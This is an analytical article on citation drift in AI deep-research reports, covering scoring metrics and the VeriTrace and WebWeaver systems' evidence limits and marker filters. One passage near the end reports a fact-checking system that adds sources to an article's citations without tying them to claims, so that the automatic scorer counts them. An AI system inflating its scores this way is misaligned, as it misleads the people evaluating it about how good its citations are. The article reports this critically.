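# Citation drift in research reports written by language models, and how limiting evidence and filtering markers reduce it

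## What citation drift is and how citations are scored

Citation drift happens when a citation marker stops pointing to the source that supports the claim beside it. The marker, usually a number in square brackets, links a sentence to an entry in the reference list so that readers can check the claim without redoing the research. A drifted marker leads them to a real page, often on the right subject, that does not contain the claim. The problem arises in deep research systems, which use one or more language models to search for sources, read them and write a long cited report.

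Wrong citations are common in these reports. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial products in the spring of 2025. On average, the linked page supported 78 percent of linked statements for OpenAI's product and 90 percent for Perplexity's, with the other two in between. Those products have changed since, but *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) still rated the citations of current systems as poor.

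### From question to cited report

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work of these systems into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. Suppose someone asks whether electric buses keep their range in winter (a fictitious example, like all the bus sources below). A planner model splits this into smaller questions about how much range the buses lose, what uses the energy and what transit agencies do about it. A searcher model sends queries to a search engine and condenses the results into summaries, or into snippets, which are passages copied word for word. A researcher model reads these and writes notes containing markers. An orchestrator model, which manages the run, turns the notes into a report and then edits it.

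Hirsch and colleagues found these roles in Nvidia's AI-Q and in MS-Agent, the top two open-source systems on Du and colleagues' leaderboard in May 2026. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator plans the report before any searching, and a separate reporter model writes it one chapter at a time. In AI-Q, a frontier model plans and assembles the report, but it depends on researcher notes written by a small, weaker open-weights model.

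Some systems also keep an evidence store, which holds all the evidence records gathered for one report. In *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026), each record contains a word-for-word quotation, a reader model's summary of the finding, the criterion that the finding addresses, the web address, and the search task that found it. A system that cites by number adds the marker number. One page can yield several records. The VeriTrace program stores the records without passing them through a model again, so each quotation stays with its web address.

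A citation marker starts out correct. For example, a program might file a transit agency's trial report as source 4, where the trial found a 32 percent loss of range at −10 °C. A researcher model records the finding in its notes and types a 4 after it. The planner lists 4 under the outline heading "Range", the section writer types 4 at the end of a sentence, and an editing model types it again when it rewrites the section to cut repetition. Finally, a script or a model renumbers the references in order of appearance, and 4 becomes 11. By then the marker has been copied five times. In at least four of those copies, a language model produced the number as it produces any other text, by predicting what comes next, without looking up the source's address. Shorter pipelines skip some of these steps, though most still have the notes, the draft and the edit.

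Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, and their measurements of AI-Q fit the comparison. Of the snippets that a searcher cut from a single page, 3.8 percent contained errors. A snippet inherits its citation from the page, so the only possible error is a loss of context. The share rose to 62.0 percent for sentences in which the searcher summarized all the pages a query returned, and to 70.8 percent for sentences in the researcher's notes. These figures include invented content as well as lost and incomplete citations, and many of the faulty sentences never reach the final report. A judge model identified the errors. It agreed with human annotators on 76 percent of a sample of 50 sentences, but the gap between 3.8 and 62 percent is far too wide for judging errors to explain.

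Reports also lose supported claims and citations when agents edit them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own reports, OpenAI's deep research agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations during revision.

### Five faults

Drift covers only some of the ways a citation can be wrong. Sorting them also requires the term "bound set", which means the evidence records that a system assigns to one section of the report. That section may cite only those records. Suppose the section on range has four sources in its bound set: a bus maker's brochure (3), the transit agency's trial of 20 buses in one city (4), the minutes of a council meeting (5) and a study of cabin heating (7). Source 12, a study of charging costs, belongs to another section.

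| Fault | What the report prints | What is wrong | Drift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | "Range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C", with a link to a "National Winter Fleet Review" | There is no such review | Only if the link is a garbled copy of a real one |
| Out-of-set error | The same sentence with marker 12 | Source 12 deals with charging costs and belongs to another section | Yes |
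| In-set error | The same sentence with marker 7 | The section may cite source 7, but source 7 has no figures on range | Yes |
| A claim that goes beyond its source | "Electric buses lose a third of their range in winter", with marker 4 | The trial covered 20 buses in one city | No |
| A missing citation | "Range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C", with no marker | The reader has nothing to check | No |

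The rows overlap a little. A source that does not exist is also outside the bound set, so citing one is a special case of the out-of-set error. It has its own row because a program can often detect it by trying the link, a check that does not catch a live link to the wrong page. A claim that goes beyond a source in the bound set is also an in-set error in the broad sense, since the source does not support it. But the marker is correct in that case, so an editor would fix the sentence rather than the citation number, which is what needs fixing after drift.

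Drift also requires that the system once had a source that supported the claim. If the model invented the claim and added a citation marker to it, the error is not drift. The two errors look the same in the finished report, so telling them apart requires the system's logs.

Invented sources have their own cause, which is the request to cite. The audit *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covered 69,557 citations from ten commercial models, and every invented reference followed an explicit request for citations. The models gave no references in the 3,030 answers where nobody had asked for them. A deep research system asks for citations on every run. It also gives the model real pages to cite, which ought to help, but *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database can still corrupt the details of a reference while processing search results.

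A claim can also go beyond its source through a change that is easy to miss. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent water" to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the original wording is accurate but the edited wording is false, and the citation marker after the sentence hasn't changed.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) instead classifies citation errors by the mismatch between claim and source: a changed number, a reversed meaning, an over-generalisation, support for only part of the claim, or no support at all. These categories don't identify how an error arose. For example, a drifted marker will usually count as "no support at all", but so will a marker on an invented claim.

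### Other uses of the term

The phrase "citation drift" has no settled meaning. Ram (2025), in *Citation Drift*, applies it to references that change, vanish or appear from nowhere over a conversation of several turns. Ram took four of Meta's Llama models and 12 paragraphs, which between them drew on 36 real papers from six fields. Each model had five requests to answer about each paragraph: summarise it and list the references, explain how the references support it, rewrite it for graduate students, simplify it for a twelve-year-old, and add three related papers. That makes 240 data points. (The abstract speaks of 240 conversations, but four models and 12 paragraphs make 48 conversations of five turns.)

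Ram's stability score is the number of references that two successive turns share, divided by the number that appear in either. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.481, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.057, and the other two models scored 0.000. The rate of invented or incorrect references ranged from 29.3 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 85.6 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

The stability scores need some care, partly because the last request asks for new papers. A model that keeps three references and adds three, as instructed, scores only 0.5 on that turn. The paper also reports a stability of 0.000 and a drift rate of 0.232 for Scout, but under Ram's definition, the drift rate must equal one minus stability, as the appendix confirms, so it should be 1. The fabrication rates look safer to use because they do not depend on that formula. The protocol had no search step, so the study provides little evidence about what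 happens to markers between a stored page and a report.

Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, use "citation drift" in a sense much closer to the one used here. They built a question-answering assistant for staff at Bloomberg after a month-long pilot in which 55 users sent about 4,000 queries to an earlier version. They say citation drift occurs when the assistant cites a valid document that does not contain the text in question. However, they measure only how often the web address a model writes differs from the reference address.

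For this measurement, the model had to copy the relevant passages from the retrieved documents character for character, each with its address. A program then compared the passages with the documents. On about 500 queries from the pilot, the address was wrong in 24.19 percent of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in 13.5 percent for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The program found no wholly invented passages, and it could correct the wrong addresses by locating the right document among those retrieved. These errors show that drift can begin before any of the report is written, but both models are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates should not stand in for those of current systems.

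In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the drafter of a set of criteria checked 15 quantitative claims against word-for-word quotations from the sources, and five failed. One contradicted its source and four stated the finding too broadly. The paper also calls this citation drift, though the four would count as claims that go beyond their sources in the table above. Fifteen claims is a small sample, but these errors occurred even though the drafter had read the papers and had no deadline.

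### Recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, the benchmark behind the usual scores for citations. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted 12 studies that had used the whole framework, more than had used any other. In ALCE, models answer questions from 100-word passages and cite up to three passages per sentence. A judge model then decides whether the cited passages support each sentence. On one set of everyday "how" and "why" questions, even the best systems of 2023 left about half of their answers without full support.

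Citation recall is the share of claims supported by their cited sources, among all claims that need a citation. ALCE joins all the passages cited for a sentence and asks the judge once whether the combined text establishes the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the judge answers yes, and 0 otherwise. Recall is the average of these scores. ALCE treats nearly every sentence as needing a citation, while later work, including Hirsch and colleagues', first has a model pick out the sentences that need one.

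Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Here ALCE scores each citation separately. A citation scores 0 if the sentence as a whole lacks support. If the sentence has support, the citation scores 0 only when it is irrelevant, and that takes two conditions together:

- the source does not support the sentence on its own, and
- the remaining sources still support the sentence without it.

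If two sources each support half of a sentence, both count as precise, because removing either one leaves half of the sentence unsupported. Two sources that each support the whole sentence also both count as precise. Gao and colleagues deliberately allowed this redundancy because human writers often cite several sources for an important point, and readers may welcome this, for instance in medical advice.

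In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues score the citations in long reports that cite whole web pages, using 100 research tasks. A judge model extracts every statement that carries a link and pairs it with the linked page. If several statements with the same link express the same fact, the judge keeps one. It then marks whether the page supports the statement in each pair. "Citation accuracy" is the share of a report's pairs that are supported, averaged over all tasks, and a report with no pairs scores 0. "Effective citations" is the average number of supported pairs per task. Du and colleagues also compared the judge with human annotators on 100 pairs. The judge agreed with the humans on 96 percent of the pairs they had marked as supported and 92 percent of the others.

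The scores can disagree sharply about the same text. Take a paragraph from the bus report with five claims, all of which need a citation, and six markers:

| Claim | Markers | What the sources contain | Recall | Precision | Supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C in the trial. | 4 | Source 4 has the figure | 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Cabin heating caused most of the loss. | 3, 7 | Source 7 shows it; source 3 has nothing on it | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
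| The agency added two buses and hired six drivers. | 4, 5 | Source 4 mentions only the buses, source 5 only the drivers | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Passengers found the buses too cold. | 7 | Source 7 measured energy and surveyed nobody | 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Two other cities plan winter trials. | none | | 0 | | |
| Total | 6 | | 3 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Under ALCE, recall is 60 percent and precision is 67 percent. Under DeepResearch Bench, citation accuracy is 33 percent, with two effective citations. The third claim accounts for the whole difference between precision and accuracy. ALCE checks the claim against its two sources together, whereas DeepResearch Bench checks it against each source separately, and neither source alone supports the full sentence. If the judge model had split the sentence in two and paired each half with its own source, both pairs would have passed and accuracy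 would have doubled.

Citation accuracy is averaged across reports, so it can differ from the share of all pairs that are supported. Suppose a second report has ten pairs, all supported. Citation accuracy for the two reports is the mean of 33 and 100 percent, or 67 percent, although 12 of the 16 pairs (75 percent) are supported. Effective citations are the 12 supported pairs divided by the two tasks, or 6 per task.

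The fifth claim, which has no marker, lowers only recall. A system can therefore raise its precision or accuracy by citing only what is easy to cite, so accuracy and the number of citations mean little without each other. In the 2025 results of Du and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had an accuracy of 94 percent but fewer than ten effective citations per report, while Google's Gemini Deep Research had an accuracy of 81 percent and 111 effective citations per report.

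Some papers, such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024), combine recall and precision into a single F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The bus paragraph has an F1 score of 63 percent. None of these scores measures a report's overall quality. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it, which is why ALCE also scores fluency and correctness.

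Citation scores from different papers often cannot be compared, even when they share a name, because papers define the terms differently. "Precision" sometimes means overlap with a list fixed in advance. ALCE itself uses the word that way for questions with a list of known answers. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, define a similar recall score, which counts how many documents from a known evidence list appear among a model's first few citations. An equally good source that is missing from such a list gets no credit. Kabra and colleagues use a looser standard and call an answer grounded if it cites at least one document that experts had picked. Newer schemes use other terms, such as consistency, coverage, textual fidelity and source diversity in *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026).

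"Faithfulness" is more ambiguous because researchers define it differently. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* uses "citation faithfulness" to mean support, which requires the cited source to establish the claim. Hirsch and colleagues call a sentence faithful if the material given to the agent producing it supports it, even if an earlier agent had already got that material wrong. Other researchers use the word to mean reliance, which requires the writer to have drawn the claim from the cited source. Buchmann and Gurevych distinguish support from reliance by using the terms "corroborative attribution", which looks for evidence that establishes a statement, and "contributive attribution", which estimates which parts of the input affected the output. If a model produces a claim from its training and then cites a page that happens to agree, the page supports the claim, but the model did not rely on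 it.

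## Limiting the evidence each section's writer can see

An information boundary limits the records in the writer's input to those in the section's bound set. In the bus report, the model that writes the section on range would receive quotations from sources 3, 4, 5 and 7 but nothing from source 12, the study of charging costs. It therefore could not copy that study's number or findings from its input.

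A model predicts citation markers the same way it predicts other text, so it is most likely to produce source numbers that are already in its input. If it is told to cite only sources 3, 4, 5 and 7 but can still see the other numbers, it has to follow that instruction in every sentence of a long report. Giving each section's writer only the sources it may cite removes the other numbers from view. The code that assembles the input enforces this limit, so there is no need for a judge model, which could make mistakes. The limit also takes effect before the text is written, which matters because deleting a wrong marker later leaves a claim without a source. A writer that never received the charging study has little reason to make a claim about charging.

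In *WebWeaver*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) add that long inputs can cause "contextual bleeding", where material from one section wrongly influences another. Their system also supplies evidence one section at a time. Zhao and colleagues make this limit more explicit in VeriTrace. They call it their primary defence against citation drift and use a deletion rule only for the rare invented marker.

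### From web page to evidence record

VeriTrace stores its research in a graph whose nodes are the concepts under investigation. A planner model sends out search tasks, each with acceptance criteria that list what a useful answer must contain. For the buses, a task might require the answer to give the loss of range at a stated temperature and the number of buses in the trial.

A reader model then processes one web page at a time. For each criterion, it returns a one-sentence answer, an exact quotation of 200 to 500 characters and the page's address, or it reports a gap. If the evidence is in a table, the model quotes the complete row and the column headings. A page that only advertises data does not satisfy a criterion. For example, if a transit agency's site mentions ten years of range figures but keeps them behind a login, the model records an access barrier because the page has no figure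 to quote.

VeriTrace discards any finding that lacks an exact supporting quotation. However, Zhao and colleagues assign this check to the reader model and do not describe a program that searches the page for the quoted words. The Bloomberg assistant described above used such a search. This search takes little compute and would catch a reader model that alters a quotation while copying it.

Another model, the evidence verifier, compares each answer with its quotation and corrects or rejects answers that the quotation does not support. VeriTrace then stores the records without passing them through a model again, but the verifier may already have rewritten the summary.

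A program also has to assign each record a global marker number, because each search task numbers its pages separately. A task on range might list the transit agency's report as page 2, while a task on fleet size lists it as page 1. As the records enter the store, the program matches their web addresses and gives the report one number, say 4, that every later step uses. Without the shared number, the number 1 would refer to different pages in the notes from different tasks, and merging the notes would cause drift even if every model copied every marker perfectly.

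### Three layers of writing

After the search ends, language models write the report in three layers, each based on a narrower selection of evidence than the one before.

| Layer | What it receives | What the program withholds | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline planner, one call | Findings for all concepts, and a list of the marker numbers and criteria available for each | Quotations | Sections, each linked to some of the concepts |
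| Section planner, one call per section | Findings for the section's concepts, an index of their marker numbers and criteria, and the plans for earlier sections without markers | Quotations, and the index entries for other concepts | Claims, each tied to two to five records |
| Section writer, one call per section | The planned claims, the quotations tied to them, and the end of the earlier text without markers | All other records | Prose with markers |

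The outline planner drops any proposed section whose concepts have too few supporting records, because a writer would otherwise have to pad the section with unsupported prose.

Each remaining section has a pool of records. VeriTrace links every concept to the search tasks that contributed findings to it, and the pool contains all the records from those tasks. This selection is coarse. If a task about the transit agency's fleet turns up one finding about cabin heating, all the records from that task, including those on drivers and depots, join the pool of any section on heating.

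The section planner narrows the pool to the bound set. It lists claims, ties each to two to five records, and can suggest a format such as a table. The planners work through the sections in order and skip any claim already in an earlier plan.

Limiting the writer's evidence moves much of the decision about what to cite to the section planner, which chooses these records without seeing their quotations. The planner has the findings, which carry marker numbers, and an index that pairs each number with a criterion. In the index, the bus maker's brochure and the heating study could look equally suitable if both address a criterion such as "energy use in winter". If the planner ties the claim about cabin heating to the brochure, the writer receives the brochure's quotation and may never receive the study's. The writer can drop the claim if the quotation doesn't support it, but it can't retrieve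 the study's record, which would have been available without the boundary.

Requiring at least two records per claim causes a smaller problem. The 32 percent figure rests on a single trial, so the planner has to add a second record that may have little to do with it. The writer can leave the extra source out, but if it cites both, precision falls.

It is also unclear what evidence the writer receives. Zhao and colleagues describe a pipeline that gives the writer only quotations from the bound set, but the simplified prompt they print includes quotations and summaries from the section's whole pool, as well as the full outline of the report. If the prompt reflects the running system, the writer sees records it is not allowed to cite, and the deletion rule has to remove any citations to them.

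The limit applies to a whole section rather than to each claim, so it doesn't prevent mix-ups within the section's own evidence. A writer with quotations for six claims can still attach the marker for one claim to another.

### From 594 records to one paragraph

Zhao and colleagues trace in detail one VeriTrace run on request 53 in DeepResearch Bench, which was to research how the world's wealthiest governments invest. VeriTrace began by treating these governments as a single concept, with two questions: how they manage their wealth and how they allocate their assets. The first search returned 42 web addresses and showed that sources tended to cover one investor at a time and answer both questions together. The planner therefore replaced the two questions with four investors: Norway's sovereign wealth fund, China's state investors, Japan's government pension fund and the federal investment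 system of the United States. This reduced the number of possible searches from eight to four.

The change also affected which records each section could cite, because a section's pool of records depends on its concepts. For instance, the section on how governance had evolved drew on the concepts for Norway, Japan and the original list of governments.

After four more follow-up searches, the evidence store held 594 records under 103 distinct marker numbers. The outline planner divided the report into eight sections, and the section planners wrote 52 claims for them, an average of 6.5 per section. At two to five records per claim, an average section's writer would receive 13 to 33 records if no record served two claims, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the store.

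The selection is this tight to remove wrong options, not to make the evidence fit into the model's input. All 594 quotations together come to between 120,000 and 300,000 characters, which many current models can read at once.

A model can still produce a record number that is not in its index. In this run, one section planner cited record 64 for a claim about Norway, although that record was not in the section's pool. A filter removed the number before the writer received the plan. Zhao and colleagues do not explain where the number came from.

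The finished report, about 25,000 characters long, has a paragraph on the Norwegian fund's rules for excluding companies. It gives a threshold of more than 30 percent of revenue for both thermal coal mining, with marker 19, and coal-fired power, with markers 19 and 27. A final clause on serious environmental damage and human rights violations has marker 21. According to Zhao and colleagues, the markers refer to the fund's own exclusion guidelines and a regulation from Norway's finance ministry, both of which VeriTrace found in a follow-up search for exact thresholds. They present the paragraph as traceable from the reader's quotation through the store and the section plan to the printed marker.

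However, the log of the same run contradicts the paragraph. Just before ending the search, the planner listed the fund's coal threshold among the gaps that further searching could not fill, on the grounds that the exclusion was "qualitative, not quantitative". The report then gave a quantitative threshold. The case study does not include the quotations behind markers 19, 21 and 27, so it is unclear whether the planner or the paragraph was wrong. The markers evidently lead to relevant official documents, but those documents support the claim only if they contain the 30 percent figure.

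### Claims that cross the boundary without their markers

Each section writer receives the end of the text written so far, so that the report reads as one piece. VeriTrace removes the citation markers from this text but keeps the claims, which stops the writer from copying an old number into a new section.

In the bus report, the section on range might contain the sentence "Range fell by 32 percent at −10 °C", followed by marker 4. The writer of the next section, on costs, receives that sentence without the marker, and its bound set contains only source 12, the study of charging costs. It might write that the agency needs more buses because range falls by 32 percent in the cold, and put marker 12 after the sentence. The claim is correct and the system has a source for it, but marker 12 points to a study with no figures on range. A filter that checks for markers outside the bound set will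 not catch this citation drift, because 12 is in the set.

In this case, the limit on evidence contributes to the error. A writer with access to every record could have cited source 4. Without access to that source, it can repeat the claim with no marker, attach a wrong marker or leave the claim out, and only leaving it out avoids a citation fault.

The earlier text is a large part of the input. VeriTrace passes on up to 15,000 characters by default, and users can raise the limit to 20,000 for Chinese and 40,000 for English. If the eight sections of the report on government investment were equally long, the first seven would total about 22,000 characters, and the last section's writer would receive two-thirds of them. The 13 to 33 quotations, at 200 to 500 characters each, come to between 2,600 and 16,500 characters. A late section's writer may therefore read more unsourced prose than quoted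 evidence.

Zhao and colleagues take two precautions against repetition. The section planner skips claims from earlier plans, and the writer's instructions tell it not to repeat insights from the earlier text. Both depend on a model following instructions, which the boundary was meant to make unnecessary. Sometimes a section also has a good reason to return to an earlier claim. For example, a section on costs can hardly explain why the agency needs more buses without mentioning the loss of range.

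One remedy would be to let the planner carry a record forward along with the claim, so that the section on costs could cite source 4 for that one point. This would slightly enlarge the bound set. VeriTrace instead instructs its section planner to use only the section's own pool and not to reuse evidence across sections. Another option is to give the writer a list of the topics already covered instead of the full text, though the transitions between sections would probably suffer.

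Unsourced claims can also reach the writer by routes other than earlier text. A model plans the claims without seeing the quotations, so the plan may already go beyond what they support. The writer can also state something it learned in training. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that VeriTrace cannot fully prevent drift, but they do not report how often a writer repeats a claim under the wrong marker.

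### One marker for several quotations

The formula for the evidence store appears to number each record separately, from 1 up to the total number of records. But in the description of the writing pipeline, each page has one number and can yield several records, one for each criterion it addresses. This difference affects how much the boundary can control.

Each marker in the government investment run seems to stand for one page, since the run has 594 records and 103 markers, an average of 5.8 records per marker. The coal paragraph fits this reading less well, because it has three markers but Zhao and colleagues name only two documents behind them. VeriTrace may have found one of the documents at two web addresses and treated the copies as separate pages, since its program identifies duplicates by address.

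Suppose the transit agency's trial report yields four records: the loss of range, the number of buses, the test temperatures and the agency's plan to buy more vehicles. If each record had its own number, the program could let the writer of the section on range cite the first three and withhold the fourth. If all four share the number 4, tying any one of them to a claim lets the writer use that number anywhere in the section. The writer could then put marker 4 on an invented claim about how drivers rated the buses, and the marker would pass a filter.

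The planner's limit of two to five records is also hard to interpret because several quotations can share a number. If the limit applies to numbers, the planner is choosing two to five pages. If the program then supplies every quotation filed under each number, the writer could receive about 12 to 29 quotations per claim at this run's average rate, several times more than the limit suggests.

One number per page suits readers of the finished report, because the reference list consists of pages. An auditor needs more detail, because marker 4 leads to four quotations in the store and the printed sentence doesn't show which one the claim came from. A system could serve both by using record numbers during writing and having a program convert them to page numbers at the end.

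### VeriTrace's citation scores

VeriTrace's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench is no better than that of several systems from 2025. It was 68.46 percent with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model from Alibaba, as planner and writer, and 73.28 percent with the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The DeepSeek version did have more effective citations per report than any of those 2025 systems. Google's 2025 product based on Gemini 2.5 Pro has a citation accuracy of 78.30 percent on the benchmark's leaderboard, slightly below the 81 percent in the benchmark's original paper.

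Zhao and colleagues list WebWeaver at 78.25 percent, a figure from its 2025 preprint. The conference version of *WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) replaced that figure with an average of 75.72 percent over three runs (standard deviation 3.1 points). VeriTrace's result with DeepSeek is within one standard deviation of that average.

| System | Main model | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations per report |
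|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrace | Qwen3.5-27B | 68.46 | 134.20 |
| VeriTrace | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.28 | 235.66 |
| Gemini Deep Research, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.30 | 165.34 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-30B | 25.29 | 22.34 |
| WebWeaver | GPT-oss-120b | 67.03 | 66.83 |
| WebWeaver | Qwen3-235B | 75.72 | 152.70 |
| WebWeaver | Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.13 | 216.99 |

VeriTrace emphasises traceable citations, but its accuracy figures are disappointing. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives a rough estimate of how many pairs of statement and page each report contains. The estimate is 322 pairs for VeriTrace with DeepSeek, of which 86 lack support, and 236 pairs for WebWeaver with Claude Sonnet 4, of which 19 lack support.

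Still, the scores do not measure how much the boundary contributes, because the systems also differ in their models and in how they search, plan and write. Zhao and colleagues averaged three runs for the quality scores of the same configuration, but the 68.46 percent comes from a single run, so we can't tell how much it would vary.

The scoring method may also lower VeriTrace's score because a sentence that combines facts from two pages, like the earlier one about new buses and drivers, can fail when checked against each page separately. VeriTrace plans every claim around at least two records. If its writers often merge them into one sentence, some of the 86 unsupported pairs could belong to sentences that their sources support jointly. ALCE's recall metric would separate these cases from real errors, but Zhao and colleagues do not report it.

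Zhao and colleagues' own experiments also leave the question open. They tested five reduced versions of VeriTrace. Four each removed one feature (the signals that guide further searching, the ability to reorganise the graph, the interpretation of new findings, or the links between concepts), and the fifth removed all four. Every version kept the evidence store and the three writing layers, and the published results cover report quality rather than citations. They also reran WebWeaver with Qwen3.5-27B, the model VeriTrace used. This would have been the fairest available comparison of the two designs, but they published only quality scores for it.

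A direct test could reuse the finished evidence stores and section plans from a set of runs, without any new searches. The same model would write each report twice, once from the bound quotations and once from the entire store. Comparing a further pair of reports, written with and without the earlier text, would measure the leak. All versions should be scored before any filter removes markers, since a filter could hide the errors that the boundary is supposed to prevent.

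### A partial test in WebWeaver

WebWeaver comes closer to such a test. Its planner alternates between searching and revising an outline that lists source numbers beside each heading. In a sample outline on Parkinson's disease, the heading for one scale of disease stages has ten sources. For each section in turn, the writer retrieves the evidence for the listed numbers and writes the text. The program replaces that evidence with a placeholder before the next section begins.

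WebWeaver restricts its writer less strictly than VeriTrace does. According to the prompt that Li and colleagues print, the writer has the full outline, with all its source numbers, and a summary of every source throughout the run. The retrieval tool accepts any source number, and Li and colleagues describe no rule that blocks or deletes a citation from another section and no step that removes markers from sections already written. The writer can therefore repeat an earlier claim with its original marker, but it can also cite a source after reading only the summary. WebWeaver restricts only the detailed evidence, which runs to about 67,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per report, compared with 15,000 tokens of summaries.

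Li and colleagues compared this writer with one that received the whole evidence store at every step, using Claude Sonnet 4 for both. Citation accuracy was 86.73 percent with the whole store and 92.13 percent with evidence supplied section by section, which reduced the share of unsupported pairs by about two-fifths. On DeepResearchGym, another benchmark, a judge model's score for how well sources supported the reports rose from 90.95 to 98.69 out of 100.

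This is the best evidence here that narrowing the input improves citations, but the two writers differed in procedure as well as in evidence. The writer with the whole store followed the method of an earlier system, LongWriter, while the other had a retrieval step and planned each section after reading its sources. Some of the gain may come from that extra planning. The whole-store score also probably comes from a single run. It is identical in the 2025 preprint and the conference version, while the section-by-section score moved from 93.37 to 92.13 when Li and colleagues replaced one set of results with an average of three runs. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gap of 5.4 points, since the standard deviation for the section-by-section writer is 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, and a newer model might lose less accuracy when it reads the whole store.

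The choice of model affected accuracy far more than limiting the evidence did. With the same WebWeaver design, accuracy ranged from 25.29 percent with Qwen3-30B to 92.13 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A small model can fail to call the retrieval tool properly or to follow the outline, in which case a well-chosen set of sources helps little.

Training closed most of this gap. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on about 3,300 planning runs and 3,100 writing runs by Claude Sonnet 4, and its citation accuracy rose from 25.29 to 85.90 percent. They kept only runs that completed the whole process in the required format but did not require the citations to be correct, which suggests that much of the original problem was the model's inability to operate the system. The trained 30-billion-parameter model was about ten points more accurate than the untrained 235-billion-parameter one, although both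 received evidence in the same way.

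## Checking every citation marker against a list of permitted sources

An information boundary makes out-of-set errors less likely, but a model can still produce any citation number, so a post-filter runs after the writer finishes a section. It checks each marker's number against the bound set and removes the marker if the number is missing.

The filter only compares numbers, so it costs almost nothing to run. A VeriTrace run with DeepSeek's models makes about 225 model calls and costs $1.96, and the filter adds no calls. It gives the same result every time it runs on the same draft, while a judge model's verdict can vary. Anyone can audit a removal by comparing the log with the list of permitted sources. The filter also ignores how convincing a sentence sounds, so if a section may cite only sources 3, 4, 5 and 7, it removes marker 12 even when that citation seems to fit.

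The list still depends on a model, because VeriTrace's section planner chooses the records in it. If the planner picks a poor source, the filter will still let citations to that source through.

### The rule in VeriTrace

Zhao and colleagues describe their filter in a single sentence, which amounts to this:

```
permitted = every record number tied to a claim in this section's plan

for each citation marker in the section's text:
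    m = the number in the marker
    if m is not in permitted:
        delete the marker
        write m to the removal log
```

Suppose the writer of the bus report's section on range makes three mistakes. It puts marker 12, the charging study, after the 32 percent figure. It puts marker 40 after a claim about battery age, although the evidence store has no source 40. It also puts marker 3, the bus maker's brochure, after the claim that cabin heating caused most of the loss, which only source 7 supports. The filter deletes 12 and 40 but keeps 3, because the section is allowed to cite the brochure.

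The check misses the third mistake because the list covers the whole section. VeriTrace could use a stricter test, because its plan ties each claim to particular records and its writer is instructed to put one claim in each paragraph. A program could check each paragraph against the records for its own claim. If the plan tied the heating claim to sources 5 and 7, the program would reject marker 3. But it would also remove correct markers from a paragraph that properly draws on the evidence for two claims. Zhao and colleagues do not describe such a test.

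A filter also has to recognise the markers. A pattern that matches one number in brackets can miss two numbers that share a pair of brackets, or a marker with the wrong type of bracket. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which describes a system that writes fact-checking articles, lists several such faults, including doubled brackets and one citation nested inside another. The system repairs them with a fixed set of rules, then replaces each cited filename with the source's web address.

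The same rules can also add a source to an article's citations without tying it to any claim, so that the automatic scorer counts it. The paper states that this step is meant to raise citation scores and does not check whether the evidence supports the sentence. A fixed rule can therefore raise a system's scores without improving its citations.

The safest time to run the filter is after the last model edit and before the final renumbering of the references. A model that edits the text after filtering can introduce new errors, and a filter that runs after the renumbering would compare new numbers with an old list.

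### Two checks in one run

VeriTrace also checks numbers before any text is written. When a section planner links records to a claim, a program compares the records' numbers with the section's wider pool of records.

This check caught an invalid reference to record 64 in the run on government investment. The planner for the seventh section had tied the record to a claim about a pause in Norway's exclusion decisions. That section drew on the concepts for Norway, Japan and the original list of governments, but the pool for those concepts did not contain record 64. The program deleted the number from the plan and logged "Removed invalid evidence refs {64}".

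The second check could not have caught this error, because VeriTrace builds the writer's permitted list from the plan. If 64 had stayed in the plan, the filter would have accepted it anywhere in the section.

Removing a number from a plan can, however, leave a claim with fewer than the required two records. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether the program checks for this afterward. If the claim about Norway had only two records before the removal, the writer received it with one.

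The log also doesn't show whether source 64 supported the claim. Pools are based on search tasks rather than subjects, so a page found during a search on China's state investors might well discuss Norway's fund. If several tasks found the same page but VeriTrace linked its merged entry to only one of them, a section that relied on another task could lose a correct marker. An auditor would have to read source 64 to find out whether the removal was justified.

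### What happens when a marker fails

VeriTrace deletes the marker and keeps the sentence, so a wrong citation becomes a missing one. The wrong source can no longer mislead readers, but without the log, they can't tell that the sentence once had a citation.

Deleting markers also improves some citation scores. If the unsupported sentence about cold passengers in the five-claim bus paragraph scored earlier had marker 12 instead of 7, the filter would delete that marker. Citation precision would rise from 67 percent (four of six citations) to 80 percent (four of five), and citation accuracy under DeepResearch Bench would rise from 33 to 40 percent. Recall would stay at 60 percent, because the sentence has no support with or without the marker.

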